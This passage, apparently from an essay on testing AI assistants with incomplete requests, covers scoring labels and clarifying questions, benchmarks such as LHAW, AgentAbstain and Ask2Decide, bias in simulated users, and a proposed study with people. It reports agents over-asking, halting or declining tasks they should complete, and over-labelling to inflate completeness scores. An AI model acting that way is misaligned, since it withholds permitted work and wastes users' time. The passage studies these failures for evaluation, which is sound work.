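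The test must also give the assistant somewhere to put a label. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents whose memory conflicted with their written procedures. In 887 runs the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those it produced no text. The paper attributes this to the response format, in which the tool call was the entire output. These runs still count as silent because the user learns nothing from them, but adding a notes field to the tool is the first fix to try.

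### Scoring the result, the user's time and the labels

The score for the result is the share of hidden preferences that the finished work satisfies. The burden on the user includes the time spent reading labels and answering questions, and any delay while the assistant waits. If the company can estimate the damage from each kind of error, it can express everything in minutes, as in the earlier calculations, and compare assistants by their average loss.

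Labels need their own scores for truth, relevance and completeness. A label is true if it describes the assumption the assistant used, and relevant if a different value would change the work in a way that matters. A set of labels is complete if it covers every assumption of that kind. Suppose a mark-up rests on four important assumptions and the assistant writes six labels. Three cover important assumptions and three concern the style of the comments. One of the six gives the secrecy period as three years, although the clause uses two. Then five of the six labels are true, three of the six are relevant, and the set covers three of the four important assumptions.

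High completeness is easy to get by labelling nearly everything. In one condition of *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, the agents that turned engineering briefs into designs also tagged the source of each value. The tags marked all eight wrong specifications, but also most of the 42 correct ones. An engineer who checked every marked specification would find errors in about a quarter of them at best.

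Trinh and colleagues score questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that needs 50 questions to cover four of five gaps finds 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions are relevant, so it scores 14.5%. The same formula would work for labels. However, it counts every gap equally, so missing the liability cap lowers the score no more than missing a minor point. A score in minutes avoids that problem, provided the estimates are reasonable.

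### Allowing for how often requests are incomplete

Suppose an assistant asks a question on 40% of incomplete requests and 10% of complete ones. If the test has 100 of each, the assistant asks 40 warranted questions and 10 unnecessary ones, so 80% of its questions are warranted.

Real requests may be incomplete much less often. If only 20% are, then 1,000 requests include 200 incomplete ones, which produce 80 questions, and 800 complete ones, which also produce 80. Now only half the questions are warranted, although the assistant has not changed. In general,

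share of questions that are warranted = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of requests that are incomplete, r is how often the assistant asks about those, and f is how often it asks about complete ones.

| Share of requests that are incomplete | Share of questions that are warranted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

To get back to 80% when a fifth of requests are incomplete, the assistant would have to ask on only 2.5% of complete requests instead of 10%. A developer who tests on equal numbers of complete and incomplete requests could easily think 10% is good enough, then find that employees have started to ignore the questions.

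A company can estimate b by having somebody who knows its preferences read a random sample of past requests. If 40 of 200 are incomplete, the true share is probably between about 14% and 26%. The sample should include requests that went smoothly. The logs that Wen and colleagues collected contained only questions that somebody had reworded, so they cannot be used to estimate b.

HiL-Bench cannot show how often an agent would interrupt somebody whose request was complete, because each of its tasks contains three to five gaps.

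### Removing information from long tasks

*LHAW* (February 2026) contains 285 incomplete versions of long tasks from three existing benchmarks. The tasks cover office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and jobs that combine many outside tools. To make each version, a language model splits the original instructions into pieces that describe the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context, then deletes one or two. Agents attempt the shortened task several times.

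The benchmark calls the gap "outcome-critical" if the agents fail every attempt, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed. This is better than relying on somebody's opinion of what matters, and the benign tasks also test for over-asking. But an agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.7³), so with only a few attempts, some gaps may look more critical than they are.

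The pipeline also discards any version that has become a different but valid task. For example, deleting the ages from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request to find all users. Discarding these versions makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable failures, but it also excludes some of the most dangerous missing preferences, such as the company's limit on secrecy, because a request without them still looks complete.

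The table gives results for the 100 incomplete tasks that combine outside tools. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete, could not ask | Incomplete, could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
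| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

Asking recovered more than half of the loss for the first three models. GPT-5.2 gained slightly more than Opus 4.5 overall but only about half as much per question, because it asked many more. Measuring success alone would miss this difference. The ranking also depended on the kind of work. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

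The description of the user also affected how often the agent asked questions and how much they helped. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and questions improved its partial-progress score by 26 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the improvement was 17 points. A company should therefore test its assistant with a description of the people who will actually answer its questions.

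A developer can also estimate the value of asking without any user, real or simulated. *AM-Bench* has a complete version and six incomplete versions of each of its 48 tasks, and nobody answers the agents' questions. Wherever an agent asked for clarification, *AM-Bench* replaced its result with the agent's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because agents rarely asked. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that one request recovers all the missing information.

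### Testing whether an agent holds back

*AgentAbstain*, the July 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, consists of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and hold back on the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random could get at most 25%.

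The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information.

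The two leading models got almost the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the rest, while Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. If a company had 100 tasks and an agent should hold back on 20 of them, Gemini would fail to do about 8 of the other 80 and wrongly carry out about 7 of the 20. Opus would fail to do about 19 and wrongly carry out about 4. Opus is then the better choice only if a wrong action does more than about four times as much damage as a failure to act, which is plausible for bank transfers but not for margin comments.

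*AgentAbstain* tests only part of the choice between proceeding, asking and halting. Asking and refusing both count as holding back, so the score can't show whether asking would have been better than halting. An agent that proceeds and clearly labels its assumptions gets no credit, even if the work would be easy to correct. Only two of the eight categories, missing parameters and ambiguous actions, come close to missing preferences. A company could reuse the pairs but would have to add its own scoring for labeled assumptions.

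### Asking about what changes the decision

A test also needs a way to establish which questions are worth asking. In November, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a test that does this with mathematics instead of human judgement. Its 43 tasks involve planning such things as delivery routes, nurses' shifts and aircraft landings. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows several facts missing from the records.

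Because these are optimisation problems, a program called a solver can find the best plan with and without each fact. The value of a fact is

minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

where a plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best one. This is the minimax regret rule again, and the value is zero if one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

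A fact can matter a lot to the user and still have no value in this sense. In one task, a company is blending sweets, and its records have outdated prices for two ingredients. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same. Correcting the price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

Many of the useful facts have a "twin" of the same form that makes no difference to the plan. For example, one driver's vehicle must be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes, while another driver's must be back by 10:40, which does not. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about the first vehicle more often than about the second.

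The four models that Tang and colleagues tested were barely more likely to learn a useful fact than its twin. Before submitting a plan, the three that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. On 17 larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. Depending on the model, 58–98% of first plans could not be carried out, compared with 5–28% when the agent had all the facts from the start.

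When an operator rejected a plan, the agent had up to two more attempts. These retries improved results a lot, even for GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing and learned from the rejections instead. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well an agent asks by its first plan. A test of the contract assistant should likewise score the first draft separately, because an employee who has to reject two drafts has done much of the assistant's work.

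Most of the hidden items were facts about the day or unwritten rules, and only 9% changed the plan's goal. Contracts also have no solver, but a tester can roughly approximate one by running the assistant once with each plausible answer and comparing the drafts.

### What simulated users get wrong

Most of these results depend on a language model that plays the user. Tang and colleagues compared such a model with people on 22 of their tasks. Nineteen participants, who could see the hidden facts, played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left that fact out of only 7% of its replies.

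That makes recovery from a mistake look easier than it is. A real employee may write "no, that's wrong" and leave the assistant to work out whether the problem is the secrecy period, the cap or the courts. The simulated employee volunteers that the limit is two years, so an assistant that never asks can do well on its second attempt, and a developer may conclude that questions are unnecessary.

The effect on the final scores was less clear. With people, 33% of first plans and 8% of final plans could not be carried out, compared with 48% and 6% with the simulated operator. The final figures are six of 79 sessions and four of 66 runs, far too few failed plans to show a difference.

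*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulated users took the customer's part in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The bias was clearer here. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, and most of the general-purpose simulators made it look better than it did with people. These simulators were politer, gave more details at once and complained less. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people.

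Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, as large as many of the differences between agents reported in benchmarks. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an assistant tuned with simulated users may ask questions that suit some employees better than others.

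In both *LHAW* and *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user already has the missing information, and more realistic manners would not solve that problem. If only half of users knew what the company wanted, the 31-point gain Claude Opus 4.5 got from asking might shrink to about 15.

Stricter instructions to simulated users help somewhat, but simulators do not reliably follow them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) has its simulated customer open with a general goal and never volunteer information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) told its simulated user to reveal one detail at a time, but of 667 audited answers to one assistant, 31% revealed two or more. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to match what they had learned about people, some features became more lifelike, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6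 out of 100.

Tang and colleagues had more success by copying how often real operators behaved in certain ways. Their calibrated operator withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures, its replies were about twice as close to people's as the ordinary operator's were. They developed it on some of the same sessions they compared it with, so it may fit new people less well. Switching to the calibrated operator raised some of the agent's scores and lowered others. With either operator, the agent did far worse when it had to ask for the facts than when it received them at the start.

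Simulated results are therefore more reliable for detecting large differences than small ones, and for comparing versions of an assistant than for predicting how often it will succeed in real work. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Those people should also judge the results, since people in the study rated as successful 71% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures.

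### An experiment with people

None of these tests shows whether a real reader corrects a labelled assumption. The labelling test proposed earlier, which compares the same draft with and without a label, could be extended to asking and halting.

Participants could be office workers who review supplier agreements for a fictional company. The researchers would randomly assign each person to a silent, labelled, asking or halting version of the assistant. The silent and labelled versions would produce the same draft, except that the labelled version would add a specific label beside the clause. The asking version would ask its question before drafting the clause, and the halting version would withhold the whole mark-up.

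Half the participants would learn the company's positions in a briefing a few days earlier. The other half would get no briefing but could message a finance director, played by a researcher with a script. This would show how often people who cannot judge an assumption pass it to somebody who can. The defaults should be wrong in only some agreements, perhaps a third. If they were always wrong, participants would soon learn to change everything, and the researchers could not tell whether labels make people distrust correct work.

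The main outcome for all four versions is whether the final document matches the company's position. The researchers can compare how often people correct a planted wrong default only between the silent and labelled versions, because the other two contain no such default. They would also record working time, waiting time, messages to the finance director, and how many people give up or paste the agreement into another chatbot. To measure later reliance, they could give everyone the same unlabelled drafts in a final session. If people who had used the labelled version missed more errors than the rest, they had probably come to treat a missing label as a sign that the draft was correct.

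*Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, has a design worth borrowing. Each scenario involves three decisions, and the assistant asks about only two of them, so errors close to a question can be compared with errors elsewhere. In the contract experiment, the assistant could ask about the secrecy period and the cap but not the courts, to test whether being consulted on two clauses makes people check the third less carefully. *Is That Clear?* also drafted three versions of every question and kept the one that two raters preferred, so that badly written questions would not distort the result.

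#### How many people it needs

If people correct 30% of silent errors, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 93 people per group, or 372 across all four versions. This assumes one planted error per person, an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and the usual 5% significance level. Existing studies suggest that an ordinary label raises the correction rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 356 people per group.

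Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss others. With five errors each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The study then needs about 129 people (356 × 1.8 / 5) instead of 356, which is still more than three times as many as in most existing studies of how people review an agent's work.

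#### Repeated use

A single session would miss habituation, so participants should use the assistant for at least six weeks, with a few agreements each week. The researchers would compare corrections in the first and last weeks, with equally difficult errors in both. They could also give some people only the two most important labels and others all ten. If the people with ten labels begin well and then stop making corrections, the number of labels is the likely cause. If both groups decline at the same rate, people may be getting tired of the task.

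Some people will drop out over six weeks. If a quarter do, the researchers need to recruit 124 people per group to finish with 93. They should still count each dropout in the results for the version that person was using, because people who find the halts or questions unbearable are the most likely to leave. Analyzing only those who stayed would make the most annoying version look better than it is.
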